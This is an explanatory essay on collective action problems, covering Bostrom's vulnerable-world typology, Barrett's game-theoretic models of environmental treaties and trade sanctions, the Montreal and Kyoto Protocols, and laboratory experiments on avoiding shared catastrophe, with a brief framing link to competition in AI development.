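# Harms that many actors cause together: what the Montreal and Kyoto Protocols suggest about the AI race

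## What is a harm that many small contributors cause together?

A collective action problem is a situation in which every member of a group would be better off if all of them acted in a certain way, but each member does better by not acting. Pollution of the atmosphere is the standard example. A factory, driver or country that releases a harmful gas keeps the benefit but shares the damage with everyone else on Earth, and its own part of the total is usually too small to notice. Governments have tried to deal with two such problems through worldwide treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which covers chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, largely succeeded, but the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which covered gases that warm the climate, fell short. The contrast may also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because the companies and states that build the most capable AI models compete with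 one another, and some of the risk each takes to move faster falls on people outside the competition.

### Public goods and free riding

Economists use a few terms to describe such problems. A public good is something that benefits everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it. An intact ozone layer is a public good because it shields people even in countries that did not ban ozone-destroying chemicals. An externality is a harm or benefit that an action brings to people other than the actor, such as the extra skin cancer that one country's refrigerants cause abroad. Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own choice, though the outcome may not be good for any of them.

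Suppose each of 100 identical countries must decide whether to cut its emissions of a harmful gas. A cut costs the country that makes it 5 units and benefits every country, including that one, by 2. Each cut therefore gives the world 200 units of benefit at a cost of 5. But a country that cuts alone receives only 2 of those units, so it ends up with 2 − 5 = −3. The other 198 units are an externality and go to the 99 countries that paid nothing.

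A country that cuts is worse off by 3 than if it had not, however many others cut. When *k* other countries cut, a country that joins them receives 2(*k* + 1) − 5 = 2*k* − 3, and a country that does not receives 2*k*.

| Other countries that cut | Payoff from cutting | Payoff from not cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 |
| 50 | 97 | 100 |
| 99 | 195 | 198 |

So no country cuts, and each ends up with 0, although each would gain 200 − 5 = 195 if they all cut. This is the only equilibrium, because if all 100 countries were cutting, any one of them could stop, free ride on the other 99, and gain 198 instead.

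The problem arises whenever a cut costs more than it benefits the country making it (2) but less than it benefits the world (200). Each country would make a cut that cost 1 for its own sake, and a cut that cost 300 would be wasteful even for the world as a whole. The example ignores that real countries differ in size and wealth and that damage is not always proportional to emissions. It also leaves out treaties, though a voluntary treaty with these payoffs would still have very few members.

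Within a single country, the government can change the payoffs. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) observes that many aspects of safety are roughly public goods, which markets undersupply, and points to the classic economic remedy of taxing activities with negative externalities. In the example, charging a country more than 3 for refusing to cut would make cutting its better choice, but there is no world treasury to levy the charge.

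### "Worse global warming"

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how bad a problem of this kind could get. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. Under this hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

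He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Both thresholds are high. Fifteen percent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years.

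Bostrom calls the present world order the semi-anarchic default condition and describes it by three features. First, states cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make illegal acts virtually impossible. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, motives vary, and while a great many people and governments act largely from self-interest, a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

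Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about small contributors imagines a climate several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as ours, so that the world faces a warming of 15 or 20 °C instead of about 3. Fossil fuels are also more plentiful, clean energy costs more, and the gases build up for a long time with little visible effect before temperatures rise sharply. People in that world drive cars and cut down a few trees because they benefit from it, and together they ruin civilization, though no one needs to want a catastrophe or be able to cause one alone.

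Bostrom concedes that the scenario is remote. Carbon dioxide was once at about ten times its present level, so complex life would probably never have evolved on a planet that sensitive to it. He suggests a less remote version involving chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial chemicals that deplete the ozone layer and also trap heat very effectively. In this version, industry would have found uses for CFCs on a far greater scale, and their effect on the climate would have been cumulative, delayed and dramatic.

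Bostrom calls this kind of exposure a Type-2b vulnerability, a level of technology at which, unless the way the world is governed changes, very many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to the devastation of civilization. In a Type-1 vulnerability, by contrast, destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can bring it about. His example is a world where anyone can make a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never do so, but a few hundred would be enough. In a Type-2a vulnerability, single powerful actors have both the ability and the incentive to devastate civilization, or to risk doing so. One example is a nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives, and Bostrom puts a race to develop superintelligent machines in the same class. Types 2a and 2b both involve ordinary motives, but in Type-2b no one actor's choice matters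 much.

This affects what could help. If a few powerful states became more peaceable, a Type-2a danger might shrink a great deal. In a Type-2b case, Bostrom thinks one actor's decision to be more careful would achieve almost nothing, and he doubts that general persuasion would do much better. He imagines an action, open to almost everyone, that saves each person who takes it a fraction *X* of yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that an *X* of less than 1 percent might tempt that many. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 percent to tempt half of them instead of 1 percent, this would avert disaster only if *X* happened to fall between those two figures.

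The guess rests on little evidence, mainly how little most people give to global charity, and Bostrom acknowledges that people may sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a harm than to do good. But the 100-country example shows the same pattern. A government cuts nothing unless its concern for the rest of the world is worth more than 3 units to it, so concern worth 2 units has no effect.

### Compelling the free riders

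In his paper, Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck, so that the authorities can stop an act of mass destruction before it happens. He thinks emissions don't require such surveillance, because dangerous levels take time to accumulate, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and society can tolerate a few who evade the rules. But he thinks closer surveillance might matter for some other Type-2b harms, such as a criminal mob that grows by killing whoever refuses to join.

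The problem is harder to solve between states. A government that could enforce any environmental rule perfectly at home might still decline to adopt one, and free ride on other states' costly cuts. Bostrom argues that an effective institution of global governance could compel every state to do its part. It could levy the charge that is missing from the example. He also lists dangers, including that a world government might fall under the control of a harmful ideology or a special interest and then never allow the experiments that would reveal a better way. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. In a note, he points out that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion, which suggests that an ordinary treaty can solve some problems of this kind.

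Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable, on the available evidence, to be confident that it is false. Nielsen calls a rough opposite the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is. He treats the two as ends of a range. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković says he thinks the urn is a poor model because it makes invention look like luck. He argues that engineers can often work out in advance which techniques are possible, so a society could map the dangerous ones and control development at the source. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's programme.

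Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* raises a more damaging objection. Tabarrok argues that even if black balls exist, they may have antidotes, such as cheap and effective vaccines that would blunt a biological attack. If every black ball has at least one antidote, faster invention makes it more likely that the antidote arrives in time. Tabarrok also argues that a global state with the powers Bostrom describes would itself be a catastrophic risk. In many of the deadliest events in history, governments killed or starved people within their own borders, and a global state would have to crush dissent to last. Tabarrok expects at least 15 percent of humanity to resist it, and if the state executed them, the deaths would meet Bostrom's definition of devastation.

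A reader who commented on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replied that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only in one case, a biotechnology so powerful that a single malicious use could kill billions. This is a fair correction, and it makes the objection much weaker for emissions, since nobody has to watch polluters in real time. But a body strong enough to make the United States or China cut emissions against its will would still hold enormous power, whatever its founders intended. Tabarrok's point about antidotes also fits the Type-2b case well, because a cheap substitute for a harmful product shrinks the private gain from using that product and can remove the incentive altogether.

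### Ozone depletion and warming

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs much of the Sun's ultraviolet radiation. It is relatively concentrated in the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 10 kilometres up. Industry used CFCs as refrigerants, solvents and propellants. The LibreTexts chapter *Ozone Depletion* explains that CFC molecules are extremely stable and do not dissolve in rain, so they survive the several years it takes them to reach the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light then breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. According to the encyclopedia article *Ozone depletion*, a single chlorine atom reacts with an average of 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the cycle. The loss is greatest over Antarctica, where a seasonal ring of wind traps very cold air and clouds form whose particles help chlorine and bromine destroy ozone, according to the US government's atmospheric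 agency NOAA (2026). UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme, lists skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage among the results of a thinner layer. Recovery is slow because, UNEP adds, the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades after a ban. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites a 2022 assessment projecting that, if current policies remain in place, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA still expects the layer to recover later this century.

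Greenhouse gases trap part of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off. The main ones that people emit are carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide. Bostrom notes that they come from industry, transport, farming and electricity production all over the world, especially in industrialized and industrializing countries. Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each year's emissions add to the amount already there, and warming depends on that total. A country that halves its emissions is still adding to it. The 2014 forecasts that Bostrom drew on typically gave a rise of 3 to 4.5 °C between 2000 and 2100 without significant action. The ozone and climate problems overlap, partly because CFCs trap heat. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage the ozone layer, but the Xinhua reporter Wang (2026) points out in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效* that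 some HFCs trap heat thousands of times as strongly as carbon dioxide.

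## What can a treaty achieve when nobody can enforce it?

Any country may refuse to join a treaty, and a country that has joined can usually leave after giving notice. If a member breaks its promises, no higher authority will make it keep them. FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, points out in *The economics of international agreements* (1995) that an injured country can go to the International Court of Justice, but the accused government need not appear there or accept a punishment. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that joining and complying must be in each member's interest. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that such treaties can do little to improve matters when many countries share a resource.

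### Who joins and who stays out

In Barrett's first model, each country decides whether to join a pact. The members then do whatever is best for the members as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself. The pact is stable if it meets two conditions:

- No member would gain by leaving.
- No outsider would gain by joining.

In the 100-country example, a cut costs the country that makes it 5 and benefits every country by 2. If all *m* members of a pact cut, each gains 2*m* − 5. This is negative for one or two members, so the members of a pact that small would not cut. With three members, each gains 6 − 5 = 1.

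A pact of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would earn 4 − 5 = −1 each by cutting, so they would stop, and the country that left would get 0 instead of 1. The 97 outsiders earn 6 each from the three members' cuts without making any of their own, whereas an outsider that joined would earn only 8 − 5 = 3. Larger pacts fall apart because the remaining members would keep cutting if one left.

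| Members of the pact | Each member earns | A member that left would earn |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 15 | 18 |
| 100 | 195 | 198 |

Barrett (1998) proves in *A Theory of International Cooperation* that, for payoffs of this kind, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to each country. Here that ratio is 5/2 = 2.5, so a stable treaty has three members. Each cut is worth a net 195 to the world, so their three cuts produce 585 of a possible 19,500, or 3 percent.

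The model leaves open which three countries join, and every country would rather be one of the other 97. Barrett shows that if they chose one after another, the early ones would all refuse. The last three would then have to join, because otherwise nobody would cut at all.

Less artificial assumptions can also produce a stable pact of three. In a version that FAO works through, countries choose how much to cut, and each further unit costs more than the last. If there are more than three countries, the stable pact has three members whatever the size of the costs and benefits, provided that a country joins when it is indifferent between joining and staying out. In one example with ten countries, a pact of three raises the world's net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. Under other assumptions about how costs and benefits rise, the stable pact can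 have anywhere from no members to every country in the world.

### Why large pacts achieve little

Suppose each cut benefits every country by only 0.06 instead of 2. The ratio of cost to benefit is now 83.3, so the stable pact has 84 members. Each member earns 84 × 0.06 − 5 = 0.04. If one left, the other 83 would each lose 0.02 by cutting, so they would stop.

The treaty with 84 members achieves less than the one with three. Its members produce a total gain of 84 for the world, compared with 585 for the three members when cuts were more valuable. Full cooperation is now worth only 6 − 5 = 1 to each country, down from 195. All 100 countries would join only if the benefit of a cut were so small that even 99 members would not find cutting worthwhile. That benefit could be at most 5/99, or about 0.0505, and full cooperation would then be worth about 0.05 to each country.

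A member stays in only because the pact would collapse without it, and one departure would cause a collapse only if the pact was barely worthwhile. When cuts are very valuable, the other members will keep making them after one leaves. Every government can foresee this, so the threat of collapse gives none of them a reason to stay.

A treaty could try to secure full cooperation by requiring all 100 countries to cut, but only if all 100 join. If one refused, the other 99 would each earn 193 by cutting anyway and nothing by carrying out their threat not to cut. Barrett assumes that they would cut anyway, because diplomats can always meet again and rewrite a treaty that leaves all its members worse off than they need be. He calls this assumption collective rationality, and his theory depends heavily on it. He acknowledges that full cooperation would always be possible if governments could bind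 themselves to carry out the threat.

Some of the historical record fits. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, the closing chapter of the 1995 study, describes the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 as a success. Its members were the United States, Russia, Japan and Canada, with Britain signing for Canada. The four banned the wasteful hunting of seals at sea, and the two countries where the seals bred gave the others a share of the harvest. If the members could not settle a violation, any one of them could end the treaty, which would have brought back the unrestricted hunting that had nearly wiped out the seals. With so few members, each had a great deal to lose. By contrast, the 81 countries in the International Plant Protection Convention had agreed to little more than setting up national plant-protection organizations to issue standard certificates and regulate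 plant imports.

Victor (2000), in *Enforcing International Law*, finds that countries nearly always keep their environmental promises, although hardly any treaty contains a serious penalty. He thinks this is mainly because they promise so little. A 1985 treaty on the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain in Europe set a target of cutting them by 30 percent from the 1980 level. Several countries had met it almost as soon as they signed, because they were already controlling sulphur to clean up city air. This supports Barrett's prediction that large treaties will be shallow, though free riding may not be the only cause. Victor also blames politicians in democracies, who look for gestures that cost little in the short term.

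### Can countries punish a cheat?

Countries decide how much to emit every year, so they can respond to what others did before, and Barrett's second model allows for this. The simplest threat is the Grim strategy, in which every country cuts emissions until one fails to, and after that no country ever cuts again. In the 100-country example, a country that cheated would gain 3 in the first year and then lose 195 in every later year. In FAO's version of the repeated game, this threat deters a single cheat, however many countries there are, as long as governments value next year's benefits at least half as much as this year's.

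But the other 99 countries would also lose 195 a year by carrying out the threat. Once the cheat was ready to cooperate again, all 100 would gain by forgiving it and resuming cooperation. A government that expects forgiveness has little reason to fear the threat. Barrett therefore requires agreements to be renegotiation-proof, meaning that the countries that have to punish a cheat would not gain by letting it off.

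He considers a milder strategy called Getting-Even, in which a country that has cheated for a year makes amends by cutting for a year while the others don't. That cut gives each of the others 2 at no cost to them. With three countries, returning immediately to full cooperation would give each of the others only 1, so they would rather punish. With four, it would give them 3, so they would rather forgive. When another country's cut is worth the same to those that cut and those that don't, as it is here, full cooperation can survive only if the number of countries is no greater than 1 plus the ratio of a cut's cost to its benefit to each country. The limit is three countries when each cut is worth 2, and 84 when it is worth 0.06, as in the first model.

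Perhaps fewer countries could do the punishing. Suppose that after one of the 100 has cheated, only two others stop cutting for a year while it makes amends. The cheat earns 198 and then 191, a total of 389. Two honest years would have earned it 390, so the punishment is just large enough. The two punishers would even gain from it, earning 196 instead of 195. The other 97 would get only 191 each and would want the punishment called off.

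Barrett rules out such arrangements by requiring that none of the countries apart from the cheat would prefer to renegotiate. He admits that this may be too strict, but adds that allowing payments between countries would not help. The 97 would lose 388 in total and the two punishers would gain only 2, so the 97 could easily pay them to resume cutting. His pessimism about large groups depends on how readily governments would strike such a deal, because the punishment would work if the two punishers could refuse to negotiate.

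### Adding a trade ban

Threatening to pollute is a clumsy punishment because it harms everybody, whereas trade restrictions can target a single country. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) gives the example of the tariffs the United States placed on imported steel in 2002. After the World Trade Organization ruled against them, the European Union prepared to tax American products, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had been crucial in the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

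Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, model what happens when a treaty makes trade depend on helping to supply a public good. To apply their model to the 100-country example, suppose that each cut is again worth 2 to every country and that trade with each partner is worth 0.1 to each side. Members of the treaty cut, and they don't trade with outsiders. If *k* other countries have joined, a country that joins them earns

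2(*k* + 1) − 5 + 0.1*k*,

and a country that stays out earns

2*k* + 0.1(99 − *k*).

The gain from joining is the difference between the two, 0.2*k* − 12.9.

| Other countries that have joined | Gain from joining |
|---|---|
| 0 | −12.9 |
| 50 | −2.9 |
| 64 | −0.1 |
| 65 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 6.9 |

Once at least 65 other countries have joined, each remaining country does best by joining too. This threshold is called the participation tipping point. There are now two equilibria. In one, nobody has joined and no country wants to be first. In the other, all 100 countries join, cut and trade with one another, so the ban never takes effect. No country wants to leave, because it would save 3 by not cutting but lose 9.9 in trade. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, had reached the same conclusion with a different model of trade.

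The ban fails if trade is worth too little. In the example, unless trade with each partner is worth more than 3/99, or about 0.03, a country gains nothing by joining even when all the others have joined. Even where full participation is an equilibrium, countries may not reach it. Barrett and Dannenberg show that when both sides lose from the loss of trade, the tipping point is always more than half of the other countries. A government that thought each of the others as likely to join as not would expect 49 or 50 of them to join. It would then expect joining to leave it 3 worse off than staying out, so the cautious choice is to stay out.

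A minimum-participation clause can remove this risk. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when 66 countries have ratified it. Until then, countries that have ratified need not make cuts and can trade with everyone, so they lose nothing by ratifying. Once the treaty takes effect, each member has 65 fellow members and would lose by leaving, while every outsider would gain by joining. The clause gets countries over the tipping point together. Most treaties end up with more members than such clauses require. Barrett takes this as a sign that the clauses usually serve to coordinate governments, not to deter free riding.

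### When would members carry out the ban?

A trade ban also has to be credible. Suppose one country in the example has made clear it will never join. Each member that refuses to trade with it gives up 0.1 and gets nothing back, so the members would be tempted to drop the ban. Harsher restrictions would hurt the outsider more, but would usually hurt the members more too.

Leakage can change this. If the members restrict a harmful product, factories in outside countries may make it instead and sell it to them, which undoes some of the members' effort. This makes it less useful for a country to act alone, but it also gives a group of countries a motive to punish free riders, because banning that trade would protect the members' own cuts. In the example, if trading with an outsider caused leakage that left each member worse off by more than 0.1, the members would want to stop trading with it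 even if they had no hope of changing its mind. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-members was credible mainly because of worry about leakage.

Outsiders may retaliate. The calculation above assumes that both sides lose the trade, but some proposals for linking trade to climate policy assume that outsiders would promise not to respond. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that such a promise would be credible, because retaliating is an outsider's best response to a tariff. They find that retaliation raises the tipping point and that sometimes no number of members is enough to make joining worthwhile.

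A threat may also seem illegitimate. Barrett thinks it is fair to punish free riders, but some countries stay out because they have no interest in what the treaty protects. Paying poorer countries for the cost of complying makes a threat against them more acceptable. But the payments create another free-rider problem, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. FAO has modeled rich countries paying poorer ones to conserve wildlife. In one case, up to 71 donors could sustain the ideal level of payments, but the total gain with 20 donors would be only 0.02. In another, the total gain with 20 donors would be 1,823, but no more than three donors could sustain the ideal level.

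More detailed models give mixed results. *Boon or Bane* (2018) suggests that the threat of trade sanctions may bring in the remaining countries only after a large coalition has formed, as one would expect if there is a tipping point. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, model two groups of countries with different fuel demand and different damage. An embargo can stabilize a global agreement, make no difference or do harm, depending on the parameter values. Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, shows that if a government values its trade and environmental policies independently of each other, linking them can increase cooperation on one at the expense of the other.

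### Participation, compliance and deep cuts

Barrett argues that a treaty on a problem like climate change must attract broad participation, get its members to comply, and require large cuts in emissions. He thinks it would be easy to design a treaty that did only one or two of these. The Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 agreement that preceded the Kyoto Protocol, had almost every country as a member and a perfect record of compliance, but it did not oblige anyone to reduce emissions.

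Fixing one part of a treaty tends to make the others harder to get right. Deeper cuts increase the reward for leaving or cheating. If members add strict penalties, governments that fear being punished may stay out or insist on easier targets. Attracting more members can also weaken a treaty. After the United States declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan agreed to ratify it only with generous credit for the carbon that their forests and land absorb, which reduced what the protocol required of them.

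Some lawyers argue that treaties don't need penalties for members that break the rules, since governments nearly always comply anyway. Barrett thinks this overlooks the countries that never join. Even when he assumes that every member complies, the pact in the example still has only three members. He also argues that a treaty strong enough to stop its members leaving can easily stop them cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. But a treaty that stops members cheating doesn't necessarily stop them leaving, because if its penalties apply only to members, a country can escape them by withdrawing.

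This argument assumes that members can see what the others are doing. Harstad (2024), in *The Politics of Global Public Goods*, considers the case where cheating may go unnoticed. If cooperation ends for good whenever members detect a cheat, they will all comply as long as the chance of detection is at least 1/δ − 1. Here δ is the value a government places on a benefit next period as a fraction of the same benefit now. When δ is 0.8, the threshold is 25 percent, so monitoring need not be perfect. But this result relies on the same threat to end cooperation for good, which renegotiation undermines. If members would forgive a cheat, even certain detection might not deter cheating.

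### Relaxing the assumptions

In Harstad's basic model, too, a pact has at most three members. He notes that this conflicts with some of the large coalitions countries have formed, which is a good reason to look at what the simple models leave out.

These models treat all countries as identical. FAO points out that real countries gain different amounts from a treaty. This makes it easier to see how a treaty might form, since the countries with the most to gain have a reason to go first, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict, because there may be several equilibria. Results also depend heavily on the assumed costs and benefits. Harstad cites Karp and Simon (2013), who found that coalition sizes can be quite different when costs and benefits take other mathematical forms.

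Countries might also do better by asking less of one another, because a treaty that requires only modest cuts costs less to join and may attract more members. Barrett thinks a broad but shallow treaty is especially appealing when spreading the cuts over more countries lowers their total cost, as it would for climate change. Each country can then make its cheapest cuts, and none has to make very expensive ones. Such a treaty would still fall short of full cooperation, but it could do better than an ambitious treaty with few members.

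Domestic politics can help or hurt a treaty. If negotiators are unsure what their parliaments will ratify, they may settle for smaller cuts, and Harstad describes research in which this leads more countries to join. He also shows that a promise is more believable when several parties at home must agree before the government can abandon it. But voters may try to get a better deal in negotiations by choosing a leader who dislikes cutting emissions. In Harstad's model, if every country does this, the treaty achieves nothing, no matter how many members it has. He stresses that the treaty's effect disappears entirely only in this particular model, though other research also finds that countries can gain by sending reluctant negotiators.

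Finally, Barrett's theory assumes that governments care only about their own country's payoff. *The Problem of Global Environmental Protection* (1990) lists moral concern for other countries as another route to cooperation. In the 100-country example, when each cut is worth 2 to every country, a government would accept its net loss of 3 to give foreigners 198 if it valued benefits to them just over 1.5 percent as much as benefits to its own people. When each cut is worth only 0.06, it would have to value benefits to foreigners more than 83 percent as much. A little generosity would thus make the most difference where cooperation is most valuable, which is also where treaties between purely self-interested countries do worst. The theory does not show whether governments are that generous, or whether they would remain so while others were free riding.

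## Do people in experiments cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe?

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by paying volunteers to play games in which a whole group can lose its money at once. Many of these games are based on one in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski et al., 2008). Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reaches €120 by the end, all the players keep what they have left. If it doesn't, they lose all of it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the group.

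If each player gives an equal share of the target, €20, each is left with €20. If nobody gives anything, each player ends up with an average of €4 when the risk is 90 percent, €20 when it is 50 percent and €36 when it is 10 percent. So the target is clearly worth reaching only at the highest risk. Groups facing the lower risks nearly always fell short, which was sensible at 10 percent because players kept more that way. But half the groups facing the 90 percent risk also fell short, though reaching the target with equal shares would have left each player €16 better off than if nobody had contributed.

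A contribution is wasted unless enough others contribute too, and Milinski's players couldn't make promises to one another. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a later version by Tavoni and colleagues in which promises helped. For the first three rounds, a computer made three players give the maximum and the other three give nothing, which left the latter richer. The rich players usually went on giving less. When everyone could announce non-binding pledges, the rich could signal that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided the loss much more often. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) also found that communication improved results, though it did not change the behavior of committed free riders.

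### A known threshold and an uncertain one

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, ten costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. For every chip contributed, each member of the group received €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than a threshold number of chips, every member lost €15. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

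Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only that it would be between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, and a computerized wheel chose it after the players had contributed. Barrett and Dannenberg also varied whether players knew the exact size of the loss or only that it would be between €10 and €20. Ten groups played each combination.

| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average chips contributed | Groups that avoided the loss |
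|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and everyone plans to give 15. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 but loses €15 in the catastrophe, plus the €0.05 that the chip would have paid. Every player's contribution is needed, so free riding loses money. But if nobody else contributes, a single player can't reach the threshold and does best to give nothing. The game therefore has two equilibria, as a treaty with a trade ban does, and the players have to coordinate on the better one. Pledges helped them do this, and 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged. Two groups failed, each because one member gave far less than promised.

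When the threshold may be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip after the hundredth lowers the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. With the extra €0.05, a player gets back €0.20 from an expensive chip that cost €1, although the group as a whole gains €2. The players face the same dilemma as the countries in the 100-country example.

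Uncertainty about the damage doesn't have this effect. One player's contribution can still decide whether the group avoids the catastrophe. A player who gives nothing instead of 15 chips saves €6, but would lose at least €10 if the catastrophe happened. All ten groups avoided the catastrophe.

People facing an uncertain threshold contributed chips, even though the theory predicts that purely self-interested players would give nothing. More than a third gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. But if all ten members of a group had done so, their 100 chips would not have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Players also proposed higher targets than the groups that knew the threshold, partly to encourage others, but about four in five then gave less than they had pledged.

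### How much uncertainty is too much?

A follow-up used the same game with narrower ranges. In it, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted where cooperation would break down. Suppose that the threshold could be any of *W* equally likely values and that the group is about to contribute enough to be completely safe. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1, loses €0.05 and adds 1/*W* to the risk of losing €15. Holding back doesn't pay as long as

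15/*W* ≥ 1 − 0.05,

which means that *W* can be no more than about 15.8 chips. With a wider range, full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

| Possible threshold | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

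When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding the loss. When it was 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. A small temptation was enough to undermine cooperation in that treatment, since holding back an expensive chip would have gained a player only €0.20 on balance, even if everyone else had contributed in full. The results in the top and bottom rows exactly match those of the 2012 experiment, so they probably shouldn't count as independent evidence.

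In a more independent test, Hurlstone and colleagues recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play a version of Milinski's game in which players lost 90 percent of their remaining money if their group missed the target. Players also made non-binding proposals and pledges before the first and sixth rounds. Groups that knew the threshold was $120 gave an average of $119 and had a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that knew only that it was between $0 and $240 gave an average of $101 and had a 42 percent chance. Hurlstone and colleagues report that the chances in an earlier experiment with the same two conditions were 100 percent and about 42 percent.

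In both experiments, uncertainty made catastrophe more likely, but the Australian result is not good evidence that uncertainty destroyed cooperation. According to the Australian paper's own calculation, a group facing the $0 to $240 range maximizes its expected earnings by contributing about $107, which still leaves a 56 percent risk of catastrophe. Eliminating that risk would take all the players' money. The groups that gave $101 therefore came close to maximizing their expected earnings, and gave far more than the $11 predicted in the paper for self-interested players.

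The Australian groups may have behaved differently from Barrett and Dannenberg's partly because they played repeated rounds, which let players see whether others were contributing. Another reason may be that every dollar reduced the risk in the Australian game. In the German game, a group that expected to give fewer than 100 chips could not reduce its risk by giving one more.

Halfway through the Australian game, some groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range for the threshold. Learning that it lay between $84 and $156 did not help groups, which had a 38 percent chance of avoiding the loss. Groups that learned it lay between $108 and $132 had a 61 percent chance, but with ten groups per treatment, the improvement over 42 percent was not statistically significant. Contributing $22 per player would have made these groups completely safe, but only two of the ten gave that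 much. Once everyone has given $22, each player has $18 left, and the last dollar given reduces the chance of losing 90 percent of that by 1/24. This reduction is worth only about $0.68 to the person who gives the dollar, so even this fairly precise warning left players a reason to free ride.

### Promises under review

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own climate pledges and review one another's progress. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports an experiment on what reviews might add, in which 195 students played a game in groups of five. Each student could contribute up to 5 cheap chips and 15 expensive ones. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, it was certain to suffer a catastrophe that cost each member €20. Above 50 chips, the risk fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. In that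 range, each expensive chip cost the player who gave it €1 and was worth €0.45 to that player, but €2.25 to the group as a whole.

Some groups had no review. In the others, players graded one another on the German school grading scale, either after pledging, between two rounds of contributions, or after all the contributions. The grades did not affect payments. Reviews led players to pledge more, and two of the three kinds also raised group targets. But grading before or between contributions did not raise contributions by a statistically significant amount.

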